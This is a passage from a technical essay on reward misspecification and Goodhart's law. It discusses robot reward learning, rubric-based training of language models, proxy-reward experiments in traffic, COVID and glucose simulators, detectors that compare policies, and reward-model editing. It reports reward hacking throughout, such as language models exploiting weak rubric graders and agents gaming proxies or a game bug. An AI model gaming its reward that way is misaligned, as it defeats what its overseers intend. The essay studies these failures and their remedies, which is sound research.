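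Their robot uses costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. A movement x has the cost θ·Φ(x), where Φ(x) lists its features and θ their weights. The robot assumes that people favor cheap movements but don't choose perfectly:

P(x | θ, β) = exp(−β θ·Φ(x)) / Σ exp(−β θ·Φ(x′)),

where the sum runs over the possible movements x′. If β is 0, every movement is equally likely, as if the person acted at random. If β is very large, the person almost always chooses the cheapest movement.

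Other methods usually fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues infer it together with the weights. The robot starts with a probability for each pair (θ, β). After each demonstration, it multiplies each probability by P(x | θ, β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If one weighting makes the demonstration look nearly optimal, the probability concentrates on that weighting and a high β. If the demonstration looks poor under every weighting, the probability spreads across the weightings at low values of β. Doubling θ and halving β would leave P unchanged, so Bobu and colleagues fix the length of θ at 1 to make values of β comparable.

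This calculation is too slow for a robot that must respond while someone is pushing it. For physical corrections, they assume that the person first decides how the features should change and then tries to achieve this with little effort. Let u be the actual push and u\* the smallest push that would have produced the same feature values. Under their approximation, the log-likelihood of β is, apart from a constant,

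−βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²) + (k/2) log β,

where λ is the cost of effort and k is the number of independent directions in which the person can push. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives the estimate

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)).

The denominator measures wasted effort. Suppose k = 3, λ = 1, and lowering the cup takes a downward push of 1. If the person also pushes sideways by 0.5, the wasted effort is 0.25 and β̂ is 6. If she pushes sideways by 3, the wasted effort is 9 and β̂ is 0.17. In the second case, she pushed hard in a direction that had no effect on the robot's features, so she may have been trying to change something that they don't measure.

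The robot then uses earlier pushes, whose purpose the researchers knew, to convert β̂ into a probability that its features explain the correction. The lower this probability, the less the robot changes its weights.

In one of their examples, the robot's only feature is the cup's distance from the table, and a person keeps turning the cup upright. Turning the cup also changes its height a little. With a fixed β, the robot treats these changes as a preference about distance from the table, adjusts the feature's weight and starts to move up and down erratically. With an estimated β, it finds that the pushes were an inefficient way to change the height and leaves the weight almost unchanged. It still doesn't learn to keep the cup upright, because it has no feature for the cup's orientation.

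### How the estimate depends on the feature list

If the robot considers all its features at once, β̂ depends only on their span. Two pushes produce the same x₁ and x₂ exactly when they produce the same sum and difference, so u\* is the same push with either list.

In their experiments with corrections, however, Bobu and colleagues calculated a separate β̂ for each feature, because people often change several features by accident. This version depends on the basis. Suppose a downward push of 1 lowers the cup by one unit, a sideways push of 1 moves it one unit away from the laptop, and the person does both. Her squared effort is 2. With k = 3 and λ = 1 again, the results are:

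| Feature tested | Squared effort of the smallest push | Wasted effort | β̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at once, with either list | 2 | 0 | Infinite |
| Lowering of the cup | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Distance gained from the laptop | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Sum of the two | 2 | 0 | Infinite |
| Difference between the two | 0 | 2 | 0.75 |

With the original list, the robot is moderately confident about each feature. If it uses their sum and difference instead, the same push from the person leaves it completely confident about one and doubtful about the other.

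The method for demonstrations evaluates all the weights together, but some of its settings also depend on the basis. Fixing the length of θ at 1 is a different constraint for each feature list, so a threshold for "low" β doesn't carry over from one list to another. The researchers also tried only 19 weightings, none with a negative weight, and the same weightings would give different rewards in another basis.

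### Results with people

Twelve people guided a robot arm holding a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the correct weighting with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, the robot's confidence was low for every weighting.

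Two variations were less successful. From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that the laptop mattered. Other people's paths passed close to the laptop, so the robot's confidence was low when it used all 12 demonstrations together. The opposite error occurred when people tried to keep the cup close to the table. The robot had this feature, but its formula favored dropping to the table at once, while most people lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration often left the weighting unclear. All 12 together identified the right weighting.

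For corrections, another 12 people each pushed the arm to change its distance from the table, its distance from them or the cup's angle. The researchers analyzed the recorded pushes with different feature lists, so the same push could be explainable under one list but not another. β̂ was significantly higher when the list contained the feature the person was trying to change (p = 0.0017).

The final study compared a fixed β with an estimated one while the robot was learning. Twelve participants corrected either the cup's height or its angle, and the robot had the relevant feature in half of the tasks. When the feature was missing, the robot with the estimated β ended up closer to the desired movement (p = 0.001), and its weights shifted less during learning (p = 0.0025). When the robot had the feature, neither measure differed significantly. Participants also reported less unintended learning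 with the estimated β, but their ratings of how well the robot completed the task did not differ significantly. With only 12 participants, the study could have missed a modest disadvantage of estimating β when the robot has the relevant feature.

Low confidence doesn't by itself show that a measurement is missing. Bobu and colleagues say their method can't separate a poor feature list from a poor model of how people act, and the poor model was the problem when people lowered the cup gradually. An interaction like Ben's would also lower confidence, though it requires no new measurement.

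They consider the opposite mistake their biggest limitation. The richer the set of rewards the robot can represent, the more likely one of them is to roughly fit the person's behavior by accident, which makes a missing concern look like slight noise. They expect that only large and varied data can solve this, since a single wrong reward is unlikely to fit all of it.

### Rubric rewards for language models

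Developers now train language models on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that another model checks for each answer. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward for an answer as a weighted sum of its scores on the criteria. The criteria are the features and their points are the weights, so an analyst starts with a written feature list. The rubric may lack a criterion or give one the wrong number of points. The grading model may also misjudge whether an answer meets a criterion, which is a measurement error like the one in the student data.

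Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, isolate faulty grading by changing the grader and keeping the answers, criteria and weights the same. They trained a small language model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong grader. At regular intervals, they measured the share, by weight, of the grader's newly credited criteria that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent. The most common mistake was to give full credit when an answer met only some of a criterion's requirements.

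Mahmoud and colleagues looked for faults in the rubric itself by comparing judgments made with and without it. In the medical run with the strong grader, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts. Judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent, and rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

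This could be because the rubrics lack criteria against padding and false claims, give too little weight to the ones they have, or both. Criteria that reward including something carried 90.2 percent of the weight, and those that check for errors or forbidden content carried 8.6 percent. Mahmoud and colleagues emphasize what the rubrics leave out, but they didn't test the two explanations separately. An analyst could do so by refitting the weights to the judgments made without the rubric. She could also look for pairs of answers with the same result on every criterion. If judges consistently preferred one answer in such a pair, the rubric would lack a criterion.

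Later work supports each explanation. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) treats the problem as partly one of weights, because the few criteria about what to avoid matter more than their listed points suggest. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies faults that no criterion mentions, such as burying a medical decision under unrequested material. It also groups criteria so that an answer earns a group's credit only if it meets every criterion in the group. For yes/no criteria, that credit is a product of features, like the interaction in Ben's ratings.

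Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, look for faults in a rubric without using any answers. They damaged 60 rubrics written by human experts, for example by deleting criteria or moving weight from essential criteria to minor ones. They calculated 17 measures of quality, most of which depend on the wording of the criteria. In 75 percent of cases, a simple classifier using these measures identified which of eight kinds of damage to the criteria a rubric had. But when only the weights had changed, 16 of the 17 measures didn't change.

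To detect wrong weights, Aich and colleagues compared each criterion's points with how many members of a panel called it essential. In 10 of the 48 undamaged rubrics that allowed the comparison, the criteria that fewer members called essential tended to carry more points. The panel consisted of five expert personas generated by a language model, so its judgments are weaker evidence than those of real specialists. The classifier also compared each damaged rubric with its original, which analysts rarely have.

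Refitting the weights in a rubric is harder than refitting those in a robot's reward. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) aims to find weights that rank answers as people do. If every criterion has the same weight, several points of style can outweigh a factual error. Overlapping criteria can also reward the same recommendation twice. But each prompt often has its own criteria, and *MetaRubric* (2026) reports that errors on any single criterion are too rare to adjust its weight reliably. It therefore pools criteria that play the same role and adjusts their weights together. If the fit is still poor after pooling, a criterion may be missing, or criteria in the same pool may need different adjustments.

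*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a preference between two answers doesn't reveal which criteria either one met. An analyst with only preferences therefore can't tell whether the grader misread a criterion or the rubric gave it too many points. Comparing answers can still help her find criteria missing from the rubric. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a method that compares pairs of answers during training and turns the differences into new criteria. Models trained this way scored up to 8 percentage points higher than models trained on fixed human-written rubrics, which suggests that those rubrics had left out something useful.

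### Learned reward models

A reward model trained directly on preferences has no list of criteria to refit. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) contrasts the opaque weights of such models with written criteria, which people can read and edit. These models are also flexible enough to have the problem Bobu and colleagues describe. A large network may reproduce nearly all its training judgments, including the careless ones, so a small training error doesn't show that the network has captured what people care about.

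The analyst should therefore test the model on judgments it didn't see in training, and compare its errors with how often the raters contradict themselves. If people repeat their own choice 90 percent of the time but the model predicts it only 70 percent of the time, the raters' inconsistency alone doesn't explain the gap. The model might need more training data. If more data of the same kind stops narrowing the gap, the text may not contain what the raters are responding to, or the model may be unable to extract it.

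A reward model can predict new judgments well and still lack a feature, just as the robot's laptop feature accounted for some of the paths that people chose to protect their clothes. In the earlier example of causal Goodhart, a reward model that has learned to use length will predict most judgments correctly when good answers are nearly always long. More answers of the same kind won't reveal the error, so the analyst needs ratings of long answers that are wrong and short answers that are right.

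## Predicting which failure will follow

A designer with several faulty proxies might hope to use the labels to decide which one to fix first. If wrong-feature errors usually lowered the true reward and misweightings usually didn't, the labels would help her do this, even though they depend on the feature list. They would be more useful if she could also use them to predict which Goodhart mechanism to expect.

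The most direct evidence comes from Pan and colleagues, who trained systems on their nine proxies and measured what happened to the true reward.

### Larger networks on nine proxies

The main experiment varied the size of the neural network that learned from each proxy. The largest network had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment. Pan and colleagues recorded whether the true reward fell, and whether it fell in a *phase transition*, a sudden change in behavior once the network passed a certain size.

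| Original label | Proxies | True reward fell | Phase transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong feature (ontological) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The merging car is an example of a phase transition. When the proxy was average speed, smaller networks merged the car they controlled onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped it on the ramp, which raised average speed but lengthened the average commute. Tests of only the smaller networks would have shown no sign of this strategy.

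In the COVID simulation, where the proxy ignored political cost, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so the policy scored well on the proxy. But the restrictions came while hospitals still looked quiet, which is when the public is least likely to accept them.

The harm from the glucose proxy grew gradually with network size. Larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but they used so much more insulin that treatment cost more overall, even after the savings from fewer hospital visits.

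The exception among the wrong-feature errors was the Riverraid proxy that discouraged shooting. Larger networks flew better, shot less and survived longer, and they earned points by passing checkpoints. The proxy left out the game score, but the behavior it encouraged happened to raise the score.

The one harmful misweighting penalized lane changes too little, and it also produced a phase transition. A proxy with the right features but the wrong weights can therefore fail suddenly too.

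### How much eight cases can show

Excluding the single scope error, three of the four wrong-feature errors did harm, compared with one of the four misweightings. By Fisher's exact test, randomly assigning the labels to the same eight results would produce a gap at least this large about 49 percent of the time. With twelve proxies of each kind and the same rates of harm, the figure would be about 4 percent.

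Even that calculation overstates the evidence, because the proxies are not independent samples from a population of errors. They share simulators, and the researchers chose how far to reduce each weight. Setting a weight to half its proper value and setting it to a thousandth are both misweightings, but we wouldn't expect them to do the same damage.

The count also changes with the feature list. An analyst who lists every term in both rewards can describe the wrong-feature errors in the COVID and Riverraid proxies as wrong weights. If we count these two cases as misweightings, misweightings did harm in two cases out of six and wrong-feature errors in two out of two. This widens the gap in harm rates from 25 versus 75 percent to 33 versus 100 percent, but a gap that large would still arise by chance about 43 percent of the time.

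There is also some doubt about which proxies did harm. Pan and colleagues mark the misweighted Riverraid proxy as harmless in their summary table, but they report in the text that training on it for longer first raised the true reward and then lowered it. The table seems to reflect only the effect of network size. If we count this case as harmful, the original tally becomes two out of four against three out of four, and chance alone would always produce a gap at least that large.

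A similar correction could change the count in the opposite direction. Some systems trained on the Riverraid proxy with the shooting penalty found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, which earned them a high proxy reward for surviving without shooting. If this counts as harm, all four wrong-feature errors led to harm.

Harm also depended on what the system could do and see. In the traffic simulation, Pan and colleagues rounded the car's acceleration to coarser or finer steps. Finer control lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward roughly constant. In the COVID simulation, testing more of the population gave the system better information, but the true reward fell slightly and the proxy reward stayed about the same. The proxy and its label didn't change in either experiment.

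The correlation between the two rewards predicted reward hacking better than the label did. Highly correlated pairs showed no reward hacking, and negatively correlated pairs showed the most. But calculating the correlation requires the true reward, and the correlation can change during training, so a designer can't determine it from the formulas in advance.

### Detecting the failure without the true reward

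A label might still help if it predicted how easily a monitor could catch the failure. Pan and colleagues tested several detectors that had no access to the true reward. Each detector checked an unknown policy against a trusted one, which came from a small or medium-sized network that people had checked. At regular intervals while the unknown policy acted, the detector compared the actions that the two policies would probably take in the same situation. It treated a large difference as a sign of trouble.

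The table gives each detector's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing would score 50 percent. Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger are standard measures of how much two probability distributions differ. "Mean" is the average difference over a run, and "range" is the gap between the largest and smallest differences.

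| Task | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, misweighting | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Bottleneck traffic, misweighting | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Merging traffic, scope | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, wrong feature | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| COVID, wrong feature | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

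When the detector used the mean Jensen-Shannon measure, the misweightings looked much easier to detect than the wrong-feature errors, on which it did about as well as guessing. But when it used the range of the Hellinger distance, the COVID proxy became the easiest case, and the merging car was almost as easy to detect as the misweightings.

One possible explanation is timing. A policy that behaves normally on most days but locks down a city too early differs from the trusted policy at only a few moments. Averaging over the whole run would hide those moments, while the range would reflect them. If so, the scores depend on when the system misbehaves, which the label doesn't indicate.

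The samples are small here too. The merging-traffic misweighting had seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, which makes 21 pairs. The detector ranked 17 of them correctly, or 81.0 percent. One more correct pair would have raised the score by almost five percentage points.

In the table's second column, 73 percent of the misweighted policies are problematic, compared with 36 percent of the wrong-feature ones. This seems to reverse the earlier pattern, but the shares can't be read as rates of harm, because one of the researchers classified each policy by comparing its true reward with those of the other policies, and the benchmark left out the ambiguous ones.

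### Later experiments in the same environments

Laidlaw and colleagues used three of the environments and compared each trained system with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. Training on the proxy without any safeguard lowered the true reward every time:

| Environment | Base policy | After training on the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 |
| COVID | −12.3 | −29.6 |
| Glucose | −72,600 | −599,000 |

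These are large losses, but all three proxies replaced or dropped a feature, so the experiment has no misweighted proxies to compare them with. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) has the same limitation because it reuses the three environments with the same kinds of proxy.

Liu and colleagues say these environments also cover misweighting, but in the traffic and COVID rewards they list, the proxy and the true reward give every shared feature the same weight. These later papers therefore strengthen the case that wrong-feature errors can be severe, but they don't show that misweightings are milder.

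In the glucose environment, Laidlaw and colleagues also swapped the proxy and the true reward. Training on cost harmed the patient's health, just as training on health risk had raised the cost, so the harm there didn't depend on which of the two the designer wanted.

### One pair of rewards, four mechanisms

The label is no better at predicting the Goodhart mechanism, as a single pair of rewards shows. Suppose a warehouse wants its orders packed quickly and accurately, but its management system scores only speed. If x₁ is speed and x₂ is accuracy, each measured in standard deviations from the average, then the true reward is x₁ + x₂ and the proxy is x₁.

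First, suppose that speed (x₁) and accuracy (x₂) are independent and follow standard normal distributions among 100 applicants for a packing job. The fastest applicant has an average speed of about 2.5 and an average accuracy of 0, for an average true reward of about 2.5. Choosing the applicant with the highest true reward would give an average of about 3.5. This is regressional Goodhart because the proxy, speed, is half the true reward plus (x₁ − x₂)/2, which here is independent of the true reward and acts as noise. On average, each part contributes half of the fastest applicant's speed.

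As an example of extremal Goodhart, suppose the system controls the speed of a conveyor belt, x₁. Up to x₁ = 2, a faster belt keeps the packers attentive, and accuracy rises by one for each unit of speed. Beyond that, accuracy falls by three for each unit. The true reward climbs to 4 when x₁ is 2, then drops to 2 when x₁ is 3 and to 0 when x₁ is 4. A system that had only run the belt slowly would have no basis for predicting the drop.

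Causal Goodhart requires a common cause. Suppose training makes packers both faster and more accurate, and nothing else links the two qualities. In the warehouse's records, each extra unit of speed comes with an extra unit of accuracy. A week of training would raise both by 0.8, while a week of improving the belt would raise speed by 1 and not change accuracy. The system picks the belt because it raises speed more, and gains 1 in true reward, although training would have gained 1.6.

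Finally, adversarial Goodhart occurs if a staffing agency discovers that the warehouse hires on speed and tells its packers to skip the final check. This raises their speed by 1 and lowers their accuracy by 2, so their hiring score rises but their true reward falls by 1.

The proxy and the true reward are the same two functions in all four cases, so an analyst who uses one feature list gives them the same label. To tell the cases apart, she needs to know how speed and accuracy are connected, how far the system will increase speed, whether it can change speed directly, and whether anyone else could benefit from the score.

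### Omitted attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a better theoretical argument for treating omission as especially dangerous. It models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Her robot has a proxy that depends on only some of them. Physical limits restrict which states are possible, and raising any attribute leaves less room for the others. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

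They first show that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, which would let it raise an attribute the proxy rewards. The proxy would increase, so the robot couldn't have finished optimizing.

This need not be a disaster, since the floor may be acceptable. But the second result shows that for any level of utility, however low, full optimization of the proxy will eventually bring the person's utility down to that level or below if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough.

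The theorem requires that, for any level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition is both necessary and sufficient for the guarantee. Diminishing returns help satisfy it, because each further gain in a rewarded attribute then compensates less for what the person loses.

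A small example shows how strong the theorem is and how little it distinguishes omission from misweighting. Let the true reward be log x₁ + log x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts the system allocates from a budget of 1. The best division is half each. If the proxy puts weights w₁ and w₂ on the two logarithms, the system chooses the division at which a slight increase in either amount would raise the proxy equally, which happens when w₁/x₁ = w₂/x₂. It therefore divides the budget in proportion to the weights.

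| Weights on log x₁ and log x₂ | Spending on x₁ and x₂ | Loss of true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.02 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.99 and 0.01 | 3.23 |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 0.999 and 0.001 | 5.52 |
| 1 and 0 | Approaches 1 and 0 | No limit |

Once the second weight is small, cutting it to a tenth adds roughly 2.3 to the loss. Leaving x₂ out is the limit as the weight goes to zero. The loss stays finite for any positive weight, which is a real difference, but it offers little practical reassurance when the weight is a millionth of what it should be.

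A spending floor removes even this difference. Suppose a rule guarantees x₂ at least a tenth of the budget. A proxy that ignores x₂ then leads to spending of 0.9 on x₁ and 0.1 on x₂, for a loss of 1.02. A proxy with weights of 0.99 and 0.01 leads to the same spending, so the forecast depends on the floor and is the same whether x₂ is missing or underweighted.

A proxy that includes both attributes can also cause unlimited loss. Suppose the designer measures both correctly and weights them almost equally, but leaves diminishing returns out of the formula and rewards 0.51x₁ + 0.49x₂. Each penny then earns slightly more reward when spent on x₁, so the system spends the whole budget there, and log x₂ falls without limit.

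Whether the theorem applies also depends on how the attributes are listed. Let a = log x₁ and b = log x₂, so that the true reward is a + b and the proxy that ignores x₂ is a. If we list p = a − b/2 and q = b/2 instead, the proxy is p + q and the true reward is p + 3q. More of either attribute is still better and uses up more of the budget, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require. But the proxy now includes both attributes, so their theorem about omissions doesn't cover it, even though the loss is still unlimited. A designer who finds an omission can therefore take the theorem as a warning, but finding none in her own list doesn't show that the proxy is safe.

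### The shape of the attainable set

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a recommender system whose designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four scores can total at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. As the system optimizes the proxy, overall utility rises at first and then falls below its starting level.

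The total loss in this example is moderate, however. The best possible scores are 5 each, for a utility of 20. A system that optimizes the proxy completely ends with about 7.07 each for revenue and engagement and 0 for the two omitted features, for a utility of about 14.1, which is 29 percent lower. It can't gain by pushing diversity or well-being below zero, because a negative score has a positive square and so uses up room too. The theorem assumes that every increase in a score tightens the limit, but here raising a negative score toward zero loosens it.

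That figure follows from the shape of the *attainable set*, the set of all outcomes the system can bring about. The simplest round set is a disk with a radius of 1. A weighted sum of two quantities defines a direction across the disk, and a system that maximizes that sum goes as far as possible in that direction. If the proxy is at an angle θ to the true reward, the system ends up at the wrong point on the edge and gets cos θ of the best possible true reward, measured from the center. A 10-degree error loses only 1.5 percent. The recommender's proxy is at 45 degrees to its true reward, which gives the 29 percent loss.

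If we replace the disk with a square and the true reward points toward one of the corners, a small error in direction still leaves the system at the correct corner, because a system that maximizes a weighted sum goes to a corner.

| Angle between proxy and true reward | Loss on the disk | Loss on the square |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 1.5% | 0 |
| 30° | 13% | 0 |
| 44° | 28% | 0 |
| 46° | 31% | 100% |

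As the error grows from 44 to 46 degrees, the system switches to a neighboring corner and loses everything it had gained over the center. A smaller error can also cause a switch. If the true reward points only 5 degrees above the horizontal, an error of 10 degrees downward moves the system from the upper right corner to the lower right one and reduces the true reward by 16 percent. The same 10-degree error in the proxy's direction can thus reduce the true reward by 0, 1.5 or 16 percent, depending on the shape of the set and where the true reward points.

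### Angles between rewards in decision problems

In a decision problem with finitely many states and actions, the attainable set has flat sides and corners. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, represent each policy by its visit counts for every state and action. The corners are policies that never act at random, and each reward is a direction. The angle they measure between two rewards is a STARC distance, so it ignores differences that don't affect how policies rank.

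This picture explains why a faulty proxy often helps before it hurts. Suppose training starts inside the set, from a policy that acts at random, and moves in whatever direction raises the proxy fastest. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the first stretch must also raise the true reward. When the policy reaches a side of the set, it has to turn and move along it. The proxy reward still rises, but the new direction may lower the true reward. Each later turn carries the same risk, and the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance keeps shrinking.

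That shrinking gain can serve as a warning. Suppose a step makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction, and the true reward's direction lies within θ of the proxy's. The angle between the step and the true reward is then at most φ + θ, so the step can lower the true reward only if φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, which means cos φ is less than sin θ. For a proxy of length 1, cos φ is the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance. If the designer is confident that the true reward lies within 10 degrees of her proxy, sin θ is about 0.17. A step that gains 0.3 per unit is then safe, but one that gains 0.1 might lower the true reward.

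Karwowski and colleagues tested a rule that stops training at this point. It prevented every fall in the true reward, but it stopped training so early that it lost 10 to 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

They also estimated how often such falls occur. In grids, trees and randomly generated environments, they drew a true reward R₀ and another reward R₁ at random, then built a series of proxies of the form

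(1 − t)R₀ + tR₁,

with t between 0 and 1. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell as the system optimized harder. Falls were less likely when the angle between the rewards was small.

Every proxy with t strictly between 0 and 1 is a mixture of R₀ and R₁, so an analyst who lists those two rewards as features will find the same spurious feature in every such proxy, whether or not it led to a fall in the true reward. The 19.3 percent figure excludes proxies that lowered the true reward from the start and those that stalled at a mediocre level, so it shouldn't be taken as the overall rate of harm.

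### A small reward for a means to an end

Small angles don't guarantee good results either. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* gives a three-state example in which a slight error leads to the worst possible result. As an illustration, suppose an automated telescope waits an average of 100 nights for a clear sky, spends one night calibrating its instruments for a reward of −1, and takes a photograph the next night for a reward of 20. Then it has to wait again. It could also keep calibrating indefinitely.

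A full cycle takes 102 nights and earns 19, or about 0.19 per night. Now suppose the designer, knowing that calibration leads to photographs, gives calibration a reward of 0.2 instead of −1. The cycle then earns 20.2 in proxy reward, or 0.198 per night, while endless calibration earns 0.2 per night, so the system never takes a photograph. Its true reward is −1 per night, the lowest possible.

If we represent each policy by the share of nights it spends in each state, the proxy is only about 3 degrees from the true reward. On the disk, an error of that size would have reduced the true reward by about a tenth of a percent. It is disastrous here because the attainable set is nearly flat. No policy can photograph often, so the best and worst policies are joined by a long side almost perpendicular to the true reward. A slight tilt in the reward is then enough to move the optimum from the best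 policy to the worst.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* proves that, in this three-state example, mixing any fixed share of a state's long-term value into its reward leads to the worst outcome if the goal is valuable enough and rare enough. The proof doesn't extend to other environments, but the paper names two properties that should make an environment vulnerable: the most rewarding states are hard to revisit, and some state that leads to them is easy to stay in and unrewarding in itself.

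Learning the reward from people's choices can cause the same error. Someone who watches the telescope may prefer a night of calibration to a night of waiting because of the photograph that will follow. A common learning method assumes that she is judging only the night itself, so it assigns the photograph's value to the calibration.

Whether such a bonus does harm depends on details that the label doesn't include. If the designer added 0.2 to the reward when the telescope started to calibrate and subtracted 0.2 when it moved on, the two amounts would cancel over each cycle, as in the potential-based shaping described earlier, and the telescope would take its photographs as intended. An analyst who compared the proxy with the true reward would find the same kind of error with or without the subtraction, a spurious reward for calibration.

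## Choosing a repair

Once the designer knows where the error lies, she can correct the reward by changing its weights, by adding a function of what she already measures, or by measuring something new. If she can't correct it, she can still limit the damage by hedging over several possible rewards or by keeping the system close to behavior she knows to be acceptable. In rough order of cost, the repairs are:

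| Repair | When it can work | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Change the weights | The true reward is in the span of the proxy's features | Enough judgments to set the weights |
| Add a function of existing measurements | The measurements determine the true reward | A new formula and more judgments |
| Add a measurement | The new quantity supplies what the old ones miss | A sensor, a survey or human raters |
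| Hedge over several rewards | The true reward is among them or close to one of them | Caution wherever the rewards disagree |
| Stay close to known behavior | Acceptable behavior exists, and the proxy is a fair guide near it | Improvements that require very different behavior |

Three people rated the coffee robot. Ana called for new weights, Ben for a product of existing features, and Carla for a new measurement.

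It makes sense to try the simpler corrections first, but each has a drawback. If the true reward is outside the span of the features, the best weights depend on which outcomes occur. Training can change those outcomes, so the designer may have to refit the weights afterward. The number of feature products grows quickly (ten features have 45 pairs), and each interaction takes more ratings to estimate than a plain weight. A system can also exploit a new measurement. If a government surveys public discontent on the first of every month, a system could lift restrictions just before the survey and reimpose them afterward.

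### Reweighting the last layer of a reward model

Many reward models that score chatbots' answers compute the score as a weighted sum. A neural network converts the prompt and the answer into a long list of numbers, the *hidden state* h. A final vector w, the *reward head*, gives each number a weight, so the score is w·h. The entries of h are features the network learned, so changing w reweights them in a basis that nobody chose.

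Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, edit this vector directly. They collected 1,203 pairs of answers, each with one good answer and one "hacked" answer that contains a deliberate fault, such as a fake legal authority or a missing caveat. For each of eight reward models, they picked the three or four kinds of fault on which the model did worst. They took the training pairs in which the model preferred the hacked answer and averaged the difference between the two hidden states. If v is that average, scaled to length 1, the edited head is

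w − α(w·v)v.

The method requires no retraining. With α = 1, moving the hidden state along v no longer changes the score. For several kinds of fault, the method removes the part of w in the span of all their directions.

On the targeted faults, the models scored the good answer higher in 62 percent of pairs before the edit and 86 percent after it, according to the averages in the results table. (The text gives a smaller gain of 21.1 percentage points.) The better of two fine-tuning methods reached about 70 percent. Editing w doesn't change the hidden state, so many of these failures were errors in the weights. The hidden state already differed between the good and the hacked answer, but the head gave that difference the wrong weight.

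However, the edit did more than remove a spurious feature. The best α was above 1 for all eight models and reached 2.5 for one. At 2.5, the part of the head along the targeted directions changes sign and grows by half, so the edited model penalizes any answer that looks like a hacked one, even if the answer is good.

There were also side effects. Liu, Bo and colleagues write that performance on the untargeted faults improved for all eight models, but their table shows that it fell for three, by 0.4 to 1.9 points. On a separate benchmark, one model's chat score rose from 32 to 64 percent, while its mathematics score fell from 36 to 29 percent.

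The repaired reward also depends on the basis, even though the faulty one didn't. Suppose the hidden state has three entries, the head gives each a weight of 1, and hacked answers raise the first two entries by 1. With α = 1, the edit leaves weights of 0, 0 and 1. If the second entry is instead recorded in units half the size, its values double and its weight halves. Every answer gets the same score as before the change of units, but the edit now leaves weights of 0.6, −0.6 and 1 in the original units. The shift toward hacked answers doesn't affect the score from either repaired head, but the change of units makes the new head reward the first entry and penalize the second.

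Liu, Bo and colleagues split each hacking direction into a general style component, covering traits like polish and elaboration, and a remainder specific to the fault. Removing the style component alone lowered performance on the targeted faults by 0.8 points, removing the remainder alone raised it by 5.3, and removing the whole direction raised it by 16.7. They conclude that the directions interact, but a threshold could produce the same pattern without any interaction. For example, a hacked answer might gain 0.6 from style and 0.6 from the remainder and lose 0.2 for its lower quality, which puts it ahead of the good answer by 1. Removing either gain would leave it ahead by 0.4, while removing both would put it behind by 0.2.

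In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) remove a direction from the hidden state instead of from the head, which gives the same scores when the head is a weighted sum. They tested five reward models for several biases. Removing one direction per bias worked for length, for the position of an answer among the options, and for a bias against hedged answers. The bias against hedged answers had cut the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percent when the hedged answer was correct. The method didn't work well for biases toward flattering the user or toward the writing style of particular language models. They suggest that these biases are entangled with quality and with one another, so no single direction isolates them.

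They also found that several newer reward models err in the opposite direction on length. Given a long correct solution to a school math problem and a shorter wrong one, these models too often prefer the wrong one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers.

### Corrections that move the problem

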